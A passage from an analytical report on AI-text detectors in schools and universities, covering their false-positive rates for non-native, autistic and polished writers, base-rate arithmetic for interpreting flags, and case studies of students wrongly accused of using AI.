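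Natarajan and colleagues suggest that language models learn mostly from texts written in the five English-speaking countries, so their writing resembles those texts. That doesn't explain the average of 0.20 in the rest of Europe, where English is mostly a second language. The pattern may also have been peculiar to that year's applicants. The average for the English-speaking countries fell to 0.14 a year later, when ChatGPT was available and one would expect it to rise. These are also averages, and a group can have a higher average without having more essays above a cut-off.

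In the same essays, the average differed slightly by gender: 0.11 for women, 0.09 for men and 0.14 for applicants who gave another gender. With so many essays, the 0.02 gap between women and men can be statistically significant and still make little difference to any one person.

Spies and colleagues found that GPTZero gave essays by applicants who needed a visa a lower probability of being human-written, by about 9 percentage points after adjustment. These essays were from 2023–24, when some applicants were using AI, so we can't tell from the figures whether international applicants used it more, perhaps to correct their English, or whether GPTZero misjudged their own writing.

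Turnitin says its detector has no such bias, but outsiders have had little chance to check. The company declined to let Davalos and Yin test it. Eric Wang, a Turnitin vice president, told them that internal tests had shown no false accusations of students who speak English as a second language. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin has acknowledged a significant difference on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

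### Autistic writers

Some autistic students who have faced false accusations describe their writing as formulaic. Chambers and Kelley tested whether a detector flags autistic people's writing more often, using posts from 13 Reddit forums for autistic people and 12 general forums. They chose general forums with fairly long first-person posts about subjects such as mental health, social situations and embarrassing experiences. The study is therefore one of the largest tests of a detector on personal writing, but it used OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector, which no school should be using now.

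The detector flagged 1.9 per cent of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5 per cent of the others, out of 59,947 in total. After Chambers and Kelley adjusted for differences such as length and perplexity, the odds of being flagged were 25 per cent higher for the autism-forum posts. Those posts were shorter on average, and the detector gave short posts higher AI scores, so the researchers repeated the test on 33,216 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7 and 1.2 per cent, a difference of five false flags per thousand posts, and the adjusted odds were 50 per cent higher for the autism forums.

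Perplexity doesn't explain the difference, since the posts from the autism forums were, if anything, slightly more surprising than the others. In the full set of posts, higher perplexity went with lower AI scores, but this link disappeared among the 300-word posts, so surprising wording gave their writers no measurable protection with this classifier. These short first-person accounts of equal length are about the closest thing in this literature to a class set of reflections.

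Chambers and Kelley point out that researchers have described autistic language both as repetitive and clichéd and as idiosyncratic, with invented words and odd phrasing. One person's writing could easily be both, which might leave its average perplexity unchanged while some other feature of the style raises the AI score, but the study didn't identify such a feature.

The comparison is also rough. Nobody verified who was autistic, and autistic people post in general forums too, which would tend to make the measured difference smaller than the real one. The two sets of forums discussed different topics, which could have made the difference look larger or smaller. Many of the posts date from after 2020, so a few may have been AI-generated. The result is a reason to test current detectors on autistic students' writing, which nobody seems to have done.

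The low rates here also cast doubt on a figure published by Jabarian and Imas. They included a free classifier, trained on GPT-2 output, that appears to be the same detector or a closely related one. At a cut-off of 0.5, it flagged 95 per cent of their human texts, while Chambers and Kelley's flagged under 2 per cent of Reddit posts at the same cut-off. Jabarian and Imas may have read the probability that a text was human as the probability that it was AI. If so, the detector flagged about 5 per cent of the human texts and hardly any of the AI ones, which is about what one would expect from a detector built for GPT-2. This is a guess, but the 95 per cent figure shouldn't be quoted without checking it.

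### Good marks and polished prose

Handwritten exams give stronger proof of authorship than a date does. Waked, Abdelsalem and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Falsely Detecting AI-Generated Text on Academic Assessment*, used exams taken in autumn 2023 by 90 first-year students at a Saudi university, all women and native Arabic speakers. The students wrote three paragraphs of an argumentative essay on whether children under 13 should be allowed to use social media, while two proctors watched for hidden devices. The researchers typed up the essays with every mistake intact and ran them through six free detectors, including ZeroGPT and Scribbr.

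Waked and colleagues compared the 30 essays with the highest marks, 30 from the middle and the 30 with the lowest. The best essays got significantly higher AI scores than the middle or low groups, which didn't differ significantly from each other. They conclude that the students who write best are the most likely to face a false accusation.

That goes further than the data. The differences were small, at 0.045 and 0.057 on a statistically transformed scale, and the paper doesn't say how many essays each detector would have flagged. It treats almost any AI score above zero as a false detection, and criticises the detectors for giving some AI probability even to an essay with a mark of 5 per cent. A score just above zero may be far too low for anyone to act on. The six detectors were free tools from 2023, and nobody has repeated the test with the products that schools pay for.

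This finding and the TOEFL result, where a richer vocabulary made essays less likely to be flagged, seem to conflict but can both be true if weak English affects the score in opposite ways. A small vocabulary makes writing more predictable, while spelling mistakes and broken grammar make it less predictable. The Saudi students with the lowest marks probably had both a small vocabulary and these errors, and those with the highest marks may have written correct, well-organised prose with a fairly ordinary vocabulary. Professional editing of manuscripts also shifted detectors' scores in different directions, so a rule like "better writing gets flagged" is unlikely to hold for all detectors.

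Software that polishes a student's prose is a clearer risk. Davalos and Yin found that asking Grammarly, a writing assistant, to "improve" an essay or make it sound academic could change a detector's result from 100 per cent human to 100 per cent AI. Those functions rewrite sentences, so the AI result was arguably justified. Grammarly's ordinary spelling and grammar suggestions made only a marginal difference. Students worried about false flags can probably keep using the spellchecker, but features that rephrase sentences are riskier.

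### Reflective coursework

None of these tests used reflective assignments from a taught course. Medical and nursing schools set such assignments often, and many must still have essays from before 2022 on file, but no published study seems to have run them through a detector and counted the errors. Personal statements are the nearest substitute, but applicants are trying to stand out, while a student following Gibbs' cycle is trying to complete six stages in the expected order. If formulaic writing is more likely to be flagged, error rates from admissions essays may underestimate those for coursework.

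The studies that do use reflective coursework don't measure how often genuine writing is flagged. *Generative AI tools in reflective essays* (2025) describes a first-year class in which Turnitin gave some essays AI scores such as 29, 35 and 43 per cent. It cites these scores as evidence that a fifth of the class had used AI. Teaching assistants independently suspected some of the essays, for instance because one part sounded like a postgraduate and the rest like a first-year student, but nobody established who had written what. The scores therefore can't show how often Turnitin was wrong, and treating them as proof of AI use assumes that Turnitin made no mistakes.

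Teachers may not do any better without a detector. Wraith, Carnegy and colleagues (2025), in *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, gave 28 educators four reflections and asked whether a student or AI had written each one. The educators could not reliably tell, and correctly identified between 36 and 64 per cent of the AI reflections, depending on the reflection's place in the set. Isley and colleagues found somewhat better judgement among five admissions officers who rated up to 100 application essays each. Even so, of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero classified nearly a third as human. GPTZero may have been wrong about some of those, but its error rates on older essays suggest that most of the mistakes were the officers'.

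Nobody appears to have measured the perplexity of the personal essays that current detectors wrongly flag. Isley and colleagues report labels for thousands of essays from before ChatGPT, and Spies and colleagues report probabilities, but neither team describes the misjudged essays. These may have been full of stock lessons, or odd and surprising enough that a perplexity rule would have cleared them. Scoring them with a free language model would take an afternoon and would be the most direct test yet of whether detectors flag high-perplexity personal writing in practice.

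Old essays also can't show how detectors treat honest writing now. Students have been reading chatbot prose for four years, and some have presumably picked up its phrases without copying any of it. If so, their writing may look more like AI than student essays from 2021 did, and false positive rates measured on those older essays would be too low. Researchers would need new reflections from students who certainly had no access to AI, which probably means having them write by hand under supervision, as the Saudi university did.

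## What does a flag prove about who wrote an essay?

The chance that a flagged student is innocent is the share of flagged essays that humans wrote. It depends on the detector's false positive rate, which is the share of human-written essays it flags, but also on how many essays AI wrote and how many of those the detector catches. So if a detector flags 1 per cent of human-written essays, it doesn't follow that a flagged student has only a 1 per cent chance of being innocent.

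Suppose 1,000 students each submit one essay, and AI wrote 200 of them. A detector that catches 80 per cent of AI essays flags 160 of those. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it also flags 8 of the 800 human essays, so 8 of its 168 flags, or about 5 per cent, are false. If AI wrote only 20 of the essays, the same detector flags 16 of those and about 10 of the 980 human essays, so about 10 of its 26 flags, or about 38 per cent, are false.

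| False positive rate | False flags if AI wrote 20% of essays | False flags if AI wrote 2% of essays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 of 160.8 (0.5%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| 1% | 8 of 168 (5%) | 9.8 of 25.8 (38%) |
| 5% | 40 of 200 (20%) | 49 of 65 (75%) |

The calculation is quicker with odds. The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. If these are 80 and 1 per cent, the ratio is 80. The odds that AI wrote a flagged essay are this ratio times the odds before the test. If AI wrote 20 per cent of the essays, the odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 20 to 1. If it wrote 2 per cent, they start at 1 to 49 and rise only to about 1.6 to 1.

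A detector that reports a probability has the same problem. Schnell points out that if a company calibrates its scores on a collection that is half AI text, the scores may be wrong for a class where AI text is rarer. In such a collection, a score of 98 per cent means odds of 49 to 1 that AI wrote the essay. In a class where AI wrote 2 per cent of the essays, the same evidence gives odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 50 per cent.

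### How many essays are AI-written?

Nobody knows the base rate, the share of submitted essays that AI wrote, but detector companies publish how many essays get high scores. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) reports that 19.4 per cent of submissions in American higher education had an AI score above 80 per cent. The figure was 9.8 per cent in Britain, 10.2 per cent in Australia, and 5 to 6 per cent for secondary students in all three countries. According to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026), half of all the work showed some evidence of AI writing.

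The share of English submissions that Turnitin scored at 80 per cent or more for AI writing rose from 3.3 per cent between April and August 2023 to 14.8 per cent between October 2025 and February 2026. The later figure comes from a newer version of the detector, so part of the rise may reflect better detection.

These figures include some mistaken high scores, but they still limit the share that can be false. If Turnitin gave 1 per cent of human essays a score above 80 per cent, false flags at that level couldn't exceed 1 per cent of all submissions. False flags would then make up at most about 5 per cent of the high scores in American higher education, 10 per cent in Britain, and 17 to 20 per cent among secondary students. For mid-2023, the maximum would be 30 per cent. The real shares are probably lower, since Turnitin aims to keep false positives under 1 per cent even at a much lower cut-off.

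A national average for AI use may be a poor guide to a particular assignment. If students write a reflection by hand under supervision, the share of AI-written essays is close to zero and almost any flag is false. For a take-home reflection that most of the class finds tedious, the share could be far above the average.

### One student, many essays

Each essay a student submits is another chance of a false flag. If the false positive rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n essays is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a student who writes 20 essays, that chance is 2 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent, 18 per cent when p is 1 per cent, and 64 per cent when p is 5 per cent.

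Errors may not be independent, though, because the same person writes all 20 essays. Garland (2026) argues in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that each student has their own false positive rate, which depends on how they write. A published rate is an average of these. Suppose one student in ten has a rate of 10 per cent and everyone else has a rate of zero. The average is still 1 per cent. Over 20 essays, 88 per cent of the vulnerable students would get at least one false flag. That is about 9 per cent of all students, half as many as before, but each vulnerable student would get two false flags on average.

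This matters when a teacher treats a second flag as confirmation of the first. With a 1 per cent error rate and independent errors, the chance that two particular essays are both falsely flagged is 1 in 10,000, which sounds conclusive, but for a vulnerable student in this example the chance is 1 in 100.

The evidence on how much errors cluster is mixed. In the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied, false flags were spread across applicants almost as they would be if the errors were independent. But in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that false positives from a free Pangram model clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. Clustering may be stronger in coursework than in admissions, because a student who uses Gibbs' cycle for every reflection is also repeating a template, while the applicants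 were answering several different questions.

### Two detectors that agree

Teachers sometimes run a flagged essay through a second detector. The second result adds less if the two detectors tend to make the same mistakes. In the class where AI wrote 2 per cent of the essays, 38 per cent of one detector's flags are false. If a second detector is equally accurate and its errors are independent, fewer than 1 per cent of the essays that both flag are human-written. If the second detector always agrees with the first, the figure stays at 38 per cent.

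In Liang and colleagues' test on TOEFL essays, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most about three of the same essays. Park and colleagues found that detectors based on simple token statistics often flagged mostly the same human-written manuscripts, so two of them would usually have given the same result for an innocent writer.

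A second detector can provide independent evidence if it works differently from the first. Visokay and colleagues ran the free Pangram model, a trained classifier, and Binoculars, a relative detector, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. The two detectors flagged 5,278 pages in common, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent.

The researchers also considered adding Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the company that made the free model. On one set of AI texts, it missed 36 per cent of those that the free model had missed but only 4 per cent of those that the free model had caught. They left it out of their estimates because including it would "count the same evidence twice". The two detectors tended to miss the same AI texts, but the data showed no similar overlap in false flags. In a sample of 20,100 human pages, the free model flagged 1,593 and Pangram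 4 flagged two, neither of which the free model had flagged. There is therefore reason to suspect that detectors from the same company make the same errors, but they don't always.

Trying several detectors until one flags the essay is more likely to produce a false accusation than using only one. If five detectors each wrongly flag 1 per cent of honest students' essays, and their errors are independent, an honest student has about a 5 per cent chance of being flagged at least once.

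### How far apart are human and AI writing?

Schnell's limit on the best possible detector depends on total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two kinds of writing are. It runs from 0, when two sources produce every text equally often, to 1, when no text could come from both. Suppose we sort reflective essays into three kinds, with these invented shares:

| Kind of essay | Share of human essays | Share of AI essays |
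|---|---|---|
| Formulaic | 30% | 70% |
| Mixed | 30% | 20% |
| Idiosyncratic | 40% | 10% |

If a detector uses only the kind of essay, flagging just the formulaic ones gives the largest gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate. It catches 70 per cent of AI essays and flags 30 per cent of human ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. Flagging the mixed essays too would raise these figures to 90 and 60 per cent, a gap of only 30 points. The largest possible gap is called the total variation distance, which is 0.4 here. This distance may be larger for a detector that uses the words of the essay, but the detection rate still can't exceed the false positive rate by more than the distance. Catching 80 per cent of AI essays with a false positive rate of 1 per cent therefore requires a distance of at least 0.79.

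Schnell points out that human writing has no single distribution. The same is true of AI writing, which varies with the model, the prompt and any later editing, and both kinds of writing keep changing. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to a particular detector used on a particular population. Schnell contrasts Liang and colleagues' results with another team's, which came from detectors built specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test. Those detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native speakers.

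Garland applies the same mathematics to individual students. A student's false positive rate is at least the detection rate minus the distance between that student's writing and AI writing. If the distance is 0.05 and the detector catches 80 per cent of AI essays, the student's false positive rate is at least 75 per cent. If one student in ten writes that much like AI, the average across all students is at least 7.5 per cent, or 750 false flags when 10,000 honest students submit one essay each. To keep every student's rate at or below 1 per cent, a school would have to accept a detector that catches at most 6 per cent of AI essays.

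The mathematics is sound, but the inputs are illustrative and nobody has measured them. Garland considers it plausible that 5 to 20 per cent of students at diverse universities write in a way that overlaps with AI text, partly because detectors did so badly on the TOEFL essays in 2023. But Garland acknowledges that a poor detector can fail even if student and AI writing differ greatly.

Newer results suggest much less overlap, at least among admissions applicants. GPTZero's strictest label wrongly flagged at most 0.3 per cent of the admissions essays in any year before ChatGPT. If the label also catches 80 per cent of AI essays, Garland's formula implies that at most 0.4 per cent of those applicants wrote within 0.05 of AI text.

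Garland expects detectors to do better on reflective tasks than on tightly constrained ones such as summaries, because students' experiences differ. This is probably true when students can describe those experiences in their own way, but a reflection that must follow six prescribed stages in 350 words is also tightly constrained.

### From a text to a person

Schnell distinguishes four claims involved in moving from a flag to a finding of misconduct: that a text resembles AI writing, that AI produced it, that a particular student used AI, and that the student broke the rules. Each needs evidence or assumptions that the previous one does not. A detector can support the first claim and perhaps the second, but it has no information about what the student did or which rules applied.

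A "human" result is limited in the same way. If a friend wrote the student's reflection, a detector that labels it human is correct, even though the student didn't write it. A student can also write their own essay but use help that the school prohibits.

Neither "human" nor "AI" describes how Schnell's own paper was written, and nobody could reconstruct that history from the final wording. GPT-5.6 Pro proposed early structures and wrote parts of the early drafts. Schnell chose the problem, checked the literature, corrected errors and rewrote most sections, then asked two AI models for criticism before submitting the paper.

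Schnell also explains that a detector could be completely sure from the text alone that AI wrote an essay only if no human could have written the same words. No ordinary essay meets that condition, however polished or predictable it is.

### When AI edits a student's own words

Many disputed essays may have been written by a student and then edited by AI. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) took 300 human texts, including blog posts, emails, game reviews and speeches, and had five language models polish each one to different degrees. They tested twelve detectors on the roughly 14,700 edited versions. In one example of "extremely minor" polishing, GPT-4o added commas to a blog post, corrected its capital letters and marked the film titles for italics.

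After extremely minor polishing of human texts by Llama 2, a small older model, ZeroGPT flagged 32 per cent of them, Pangram 43 per cent and GPTZero 65 per cent. These figures depend on very low cut-offs, which Saha and Feizi chose because they best separated unedited human texts from fully AI-written ones. A GPTZero score of 0.03 or a Pangram score of 0.01 was enough for a flag. At those cut-offs, GPTZero also flagged 7.5 per cent of the unedited human texts, but Pangram flagged none, so Pangram's rise to 43 per cent is more informative. The flag rate also varied with the editing model. Averaged across detectors, it was 45 per cent for extremely minor polishing by Llama 2 and between 25 and 32 per cent for the same level of polishing by the other models.

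Most of the detectors could not tell light editing from heavy editing. One RoBERTa-based classifier flagged 48 per cent of texts after minor polishing and 52 per cent after major polishing. A flag from such a detector gives a teacher almost no information about how much the AI changed.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used newer detectors and an ordinary cut-off of 0.5. They had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. The table gives the share of texts each detector flagged.

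| Text | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| The same abstracts after AI rewriting | 64% | 38% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| The same abstracts after AI rewriting | 80% | 49% |

The older abstracts give the clearer comparison, because some of the newer authors may already have used AI. With no false flags among 306 older abstracts, the actual false positive rate could still be about 1 per cent, but the rewriting clearly caused the flags.

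Karr and colleagues call these edits light, but the model's instructions were to rewrite the abstract so that it sounded "better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes. The figures therefore don't apply to spelling corrections alone. The texts were research abstracts, and no comparable test appears to exist for student reflections.

Whether a flag on rewritten text is false depends on what the detector is supposed to find. Suppose the student nurse wrote an account of the alarm and asked a chatbot to improve the wording. If the school prohibits all generative AI, the flag correctly points to a violation. If the school allows AI to improve language as long as the ideas are the student's own, the flag is correct about the wording, but an accusation based on it would be wrong. If the school allows only grammar correction, whether the student broke the rule depends on how much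 the chatbot rewrote, which the score doesn't measure.

For this reason, Karr and colleagues report the 64 per cent figure separately, as the risk to someone who used AI only to edit, rather than as a false positive rate. They also found that software designed to disguise AI writing evaded both detectors almost completely, so a student who openly edits with AI can face a higher risk than one who sets out to deceive.

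### When a flag is strong evidence

Nearly all flags are correct when the false positive rate is very low and AI use is common, so the base-rate problem doesn't make every flag weak. In Isley and colleagues' data, GPTZero gave its strictest label to 29.4 per cent of essays in 2025. If the label's false positive rate was still no higher than 0.3 per cent, at most about 1 per cent of those flags were false. Before ChatGPT, almost every essay with that label was presumably flagged by mistake, and the label became reliable because so many applicants started using AI.

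Counting applicants instead of essays gives a slightly less reassuring result. In 2025, 56.1 per cent of applicants had at least one essay with the strictest label, compared with at most 1.4 per cent in any year before ChatGPT. Up to 2.5 per cent of the flagged applicants could therefore have been innocent.

A low false positive rate makes a flag more reliable, even where AI use is rare. If AI wrote 2 per cent of essays and the detector catches 80 per cent of those, about 16 per cent of flags are false at a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent, compared with 38 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. Ignoring such a flag would also be a mistake. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) acknowledges that every detector makes errors and that most struggle with essays written jointly by people and AI, but it favours training and responsible use over outright bans.

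For an individual student, the evidence may be weaker than the averages suggest. The error rates above come from application essays, not coursework. The detector may falsely flag that student's writing unusually often, or the student may have used AI only in ways the school allows. Whether the remaining doubt matters also depends on the school's standard of proof.

Even a very reliable detector can produce many false flags if a university uses it on every essay. Suppose a university checks 20 essays from each of 10,000 students, AI wrote a fifth of the essays, and the false positive rate is 0.1 per cent. If the detector catches 80 per cent of the AI essays, it flags 32,000 of those and 160 human-written ones. Only 0.5 per cent of the flags are false, but a teacher who received one of those 160 could not tell from the flag alone that it was a mistake.

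## What happens to students who are wrongly accused?

In the best-documented cases, students eventually got their grade or clean record back. One needed a lawsuit and more than fourteen months, and most had to produce the evidence themselves. These cases aren't a fair sample, because reporters seldom hear from students who quietly accept a penalty for something they didn't do.

A student can win a court case or an ombudsman complaint without anyone establishing who wrote the essay, because courts and ombudsmen usually ask whether the university followed its own rules and gave reasons for its decision. An editing history is better evidence of authorship than a win, but few of the published cases include one.

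### A history essay at Adelphi University

Orion Newby enrolled at Adelphi, a private university in New York State, in August 2024. He has been diagnosed with autism and joined a programme that offers autistic students tutoring and other support. That November he submitted an essay for a course called World Civilization, after getting help from one of the programme's tutors. *Adelphi student sues university over allegations he used AI to write essay* (Roth, 2025) describes the essay as a history paper about Christianity, so it wasn't personal writing.

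According to the judge's decision in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100 per cent, and the professor gave it a zero. Newby met the professor three days later and denied using AI. His court petition says he also denied using Grammarly, but the professor's report says he admitted using it. The professor filed that report the same day and recommended a three-hour course on academic integrity. Newby objected in writing. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's, and he reported that both gave it a 0 per cent chance of being AI-written.

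On 3 December the university's academic integrity officer told Newby he had broken the rules. He had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days, or the university would block his registration. The professor emailed Newby the next day, apparently surprised, because he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision. Instead, the system seemed to hold students responsible by default unless they objected again. Newby appealed on 5 December, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later.

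The workshop was a mild penalty, but Newby's parents learned that a second offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*, and they hired a lawyer. Newby went to court in July 2025. On 28 January 2026 Judge Marber annulled the finding as "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered Adelphi to remove it from his record, mainly because the professor's email undermined the accusation. Adelphi had also failed to give Newby the chance to consult an adviser, ignored the results from the other two detectors, and let one person decide both the case and the appeal.

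Marber made no finding about who wrote the essay, although CBS News reported that the court found Newby had not used AI. New York courts ask only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules. The email can also be read more mildly, since the professor was advising Newby on how to word an appeal and never quite said that the accusation was wrong. The evidence for Newby's innocence is his own account, the known help from a tutor, and the results of two free detectors that may well be less accurate than Turnitin. The university's case was hardly stronger, consisting of a Turnitin score and a view, quoted by Newsday, that the essay was "too advanced" for a first-year student.

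Newby had also asked for his tuition fees and costs, but the judge didn't award them. Newby, by then a second-year history major, told Newsday, "It feels incredible to finally have my name cleared."

### A cover letter and a reading summary

Leigh Burrell's case is closer to personal writing, and the evidence for her is better. *A new headache for honest students* (Holtermann, 2025) reports that she was a student at the University of Houston-Downtown when a professor gave her zero for a mock cover letter worth 15 per cent of her final grade in a required writing course. Turnitin had flagged the letter, though the story doesn't give the score.

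A cover letter is first-person writing about the author's experience, but it's also highly conventional, with standard openings and claims about being a hard worker. If predictable wording still raises Turnitin's scores, a cover letter that a student wrote without AI could easily be flagged by mistake.

Of the students named here, Burrell came closest to proving her innocence. She had written her letter in Google Docs, which records changes. The New York Times reviewed the history and found that she had drafted and revised the letter over two days. She sent the chair of the English department a 15-page PDF of time-stamped screenshots and notes, and got her grade back. A student could fake such a history by slowly retyping a chatbot's answer, but would have little reason to spend two days doing it.

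*Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports a later dispute at the university, in which a final-year student successfully appealed an F that followed an accusation of AI use.

Davalos and Yin describe the case of Moira Olmsted, who was training to be a teacher at Central Methodist University in 2023. She had a toddler, was expecting a second child, and took courses online to fit them around her family. One course required her to write three reading summaries a week, which were not personal writing. A few weeks into the term, she got a zero for one of them. Her teacher explained that a detector, which Olmsted says was Turnitin, had judged it likely to be AI-generated and had flagged her work at least once before.

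She replied that she is autistic and writes in a formulaic way that someone could mistake for AI. The university changed the grade but warned her that the teacher would treat another flag like plagiarism. Nobody appears to have established who wrote the summary, so her innocence rests on her own word, though the university evidently found her explanation good enough.

The university's warning to Olmsted that it would take the next flag more seriously may have mattered more than the zero. Over a 15-week term with three summaries a week, even a 1 per cent false positive rate would give an honest student about a 36 per cent chance of at least one false flag, if errors were independent. If Olmsted is right that her style triggers the detector, her chance was higher.

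Two other students in the same article fared differently. Ken Sahib, who grew up mostly in Italy, got a zero for summarising a reading in a computer networking course. His teacher wrote that "every tool I tried" gave the same result, but this may mean only that the tools share the same weaknesses. Sahib passed the course, but he and the professor "barely spoke" afterwards. Marley Stevens, at the University of North Georgia, was put on probation for a year after a disciplinary hearing found that she had cheated. She insisted that she had used only Grammarly's ordinary spelling and grammar features, and no public evidence settles the matter either way.

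### Personal statements at Wilcox High School

The published case closest to reflective writing comes from Wilcox High School, where final-year students taking Advanced Placement Literature submitted personal statements in October, probably of 2025. Their teacher, Mr Jackson, told the school newspaper, the Wilcox Scribe, that Turnitin flagged about 60 per cent of the statements, many with scores of 75, 90 or 100 per cent.

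The students and the teacher had several explanations for the flags. Rohan Sainani, whose essay passed, credited his "atrocious" spelling and grammar, and thought his classmates had been flagged because they polished an important essay with unusual care. Jackson accepted that some flags might be mistaken, perhaps because personal statements are more narrative and creative than ordinary schoolwork. But he also suspected that students had asked Grammarly or a chatbot to improve their drafts. Many of the flagged students had shared their essays with private tutors, and he wondered whether the tutors had run the essays through AI. In that case Turnitin would be right about the text, but the student might not know that AI had been used.

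Jackson's suspicion fits the numbers better. If half of the flags were false, then 30 per cent of the essays were AI-written and correctly flagged, and at most 70 per cent were human. Turnitin would then have wrongly flagged at least 30 of every 70 human essays, or 43 per cent. In recent tests, GPTZero and Pangram made errors on no more than about 3 per cent of genuine application essays. Turnitin is a different product, and the Scribe notes that the company admits to more false positives in secondary schools, but a gap that large would be surprising. AI polishing would explain the high rate of flags even if no student had asked a chatbot for a whole essay.

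But another student, Jocelyn Wang, said that several of her classmates asked teachers to run essays from before ChatGPT through Turnitin, and that Turnitin flagged those too. If that is right, it's the best evidence in this case that the detector was misjudging honest work. The article doesn't include the number of essays or confirmation from a teacher.

Jackson and a colleague let everyone revise and resubmit without penalty, and Turnitin flagged only about 17 per cent of the new versions. Jackson asked what the students had done in between, and took the drop as a sign that some of the original flags were correct. But an honest student with a flagged essay also has good reason to reword it until the score falls, so the drop would be expected whether students had cheated and started again or had written the original themselves.

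For the essays that Turnitin flagged a second time, the teachers checked document histories and met each student. Students they found to have used AI could make up the assignment by writing under timed conditions. The article doesn't say how many students that was, so it shows that some were guilty but doesn't establish that any particular student was innocent. This was a fairly generous way to treat a doubtful flag, and it took the teachers a great deal of work. Jackson called the process "long" and "painstaking" and didn't want to do it again.

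A smaller case at a Maryland high school also involved personal writing. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old who had been accused of using AI on three assignments in two classes that school year. One of the assignments included a description of the music she listens to. Her teacher sent her a screenshot from a detector that showed a 30.76 per cent probability of AI use. Ostovitz replied that she hadn't used AI and asked the teacher to try another detector. The teacher didn't respond, and Ostovitz received a lower grade.

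Taken at face value, a probability of 30.76 per cent means that the text was more likely written by a human than by AI. NPR doesn't name the detector, but Edward Tian, the head of GPTZero, told NPR that this is how to read a GPTZero score below 50. So the teacher may have penalised Ostovitz over a result that favoured her. Two months later, her mother met the teacher, who said they had never received the message. According to her mother, the teacher no longer believed that Ostovitz had used AI. The story mentions no editing history or other proof.

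### Complaints to the ombudsman

Students in England and Wales who have exhausted their university's appeals can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, a higher education ombudsman. In July 2025 it published summaries of six complaints about alleged AI use, as Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reported. The summaries are anonymous and don't give the essays' topics, so some of the essays could have been reflective.

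The Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *AI and academic misconduct* describes a complaint from an autistic student whose university accused them of including large sections of AI text in an essay. The student sent in details of their planning and notes but couldn't face a hearing because of anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement. A panel compared the essay with some of the student's other work, found misconduct and gave a mark of zero, with any resubmission capped at a pass. The student appealed, pointing out that the same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as genuine, but the university rejected the appeal.

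The ombudsman upheld the complaint because the panel had not properly considered the planning evidence, shown the student everything it relied on, or given adequate reasons. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. That finding does not prove the student's innocence, but the university reached it despite having every incentive to stand by its first decision. The earlier flag also deserved more attention, since a detector that has misjudged a student's style once may well do so again.

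Another summary in the Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an international student whose coursework Turnitin had flagged. Examiners questioned the student in a viva, an oral examination, and gave the work zero because they thought the student didn't understand it well enough. The student replied that a lot of time had passed since they wrote it, and that they had used Grammarly because they believed the rules allowed it. The ombudsman upheld this complaint too, partly because the university had shared none of its evidence beforehand and never asked how the student had done the assignment. The summary doesn't establish whether AI wrote the coursework.

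In a third case, a panel wrongly took a student to have admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. According to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the transcript showed only that the student had looked up synonyms on Google because English wasn't their first language. The university had lowered the student's whole degree mark by 10 per cent. The Office told the university to reconsider the AI allegation but let stand a separate finding that the student had received too much help from another person.

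That student's penalties also included a reflective essay on academic integrity. If Hoodline's *U-M 'Chatbot' Crackdown Backfires as Ann Arbor Student Sues to Save Diploma* (2026), an AI-assisted news item, is accurate, a University of Michigan student alleges in a lawsuit that the university mistook writing habits linked to her disability for AI, then ordered probation and a reflective essay. This is a peculiar punishment for an innocent student, who has to write sincerely about what they learned from something they didn't do, presumably in the stock phrases that such essays call for.

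Some complainants have weak cases. One postgraduate's flagged work also cited sources that don't exist, a common sign of chatbot use. The student blamed careless note-taking and supplied earlier drafts, and the university agreed to reconsider after the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) questioned its reasoning. The OIA rejected a complaint from another student, who had told examiners that AI helped with their dissertation. In the United States, Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that a student named Yang lost a court case against the University of Minnesota in which his objections included its use of an AI-probability score as evidence. A university can win in court despite a questionable score if the judges think its procedure was fair.

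*Casework note*, from the ombudsman the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, says that the office still receives few complaints about AI, even though universities report more cases internally. It suggests that students with light penalties may not bother to complain. The small number of complaints is therefore not good evidence that false accusations are rare.

### Six months with results withheld

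An accusation can harm a student before the university reaches a verdict. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, describes a student, Madeleine, who was on her final nursing placement at Australian Catholic University and applying for jobs when the university accused her by email of using AI. The university took six months to clear her, and during that time her transcript was marked "results withheld". She is convinced that this is part of the reason she didn't get a graduate post, which most nursing employers there expect. Her belief is plausible, but only the employers could confirm it.

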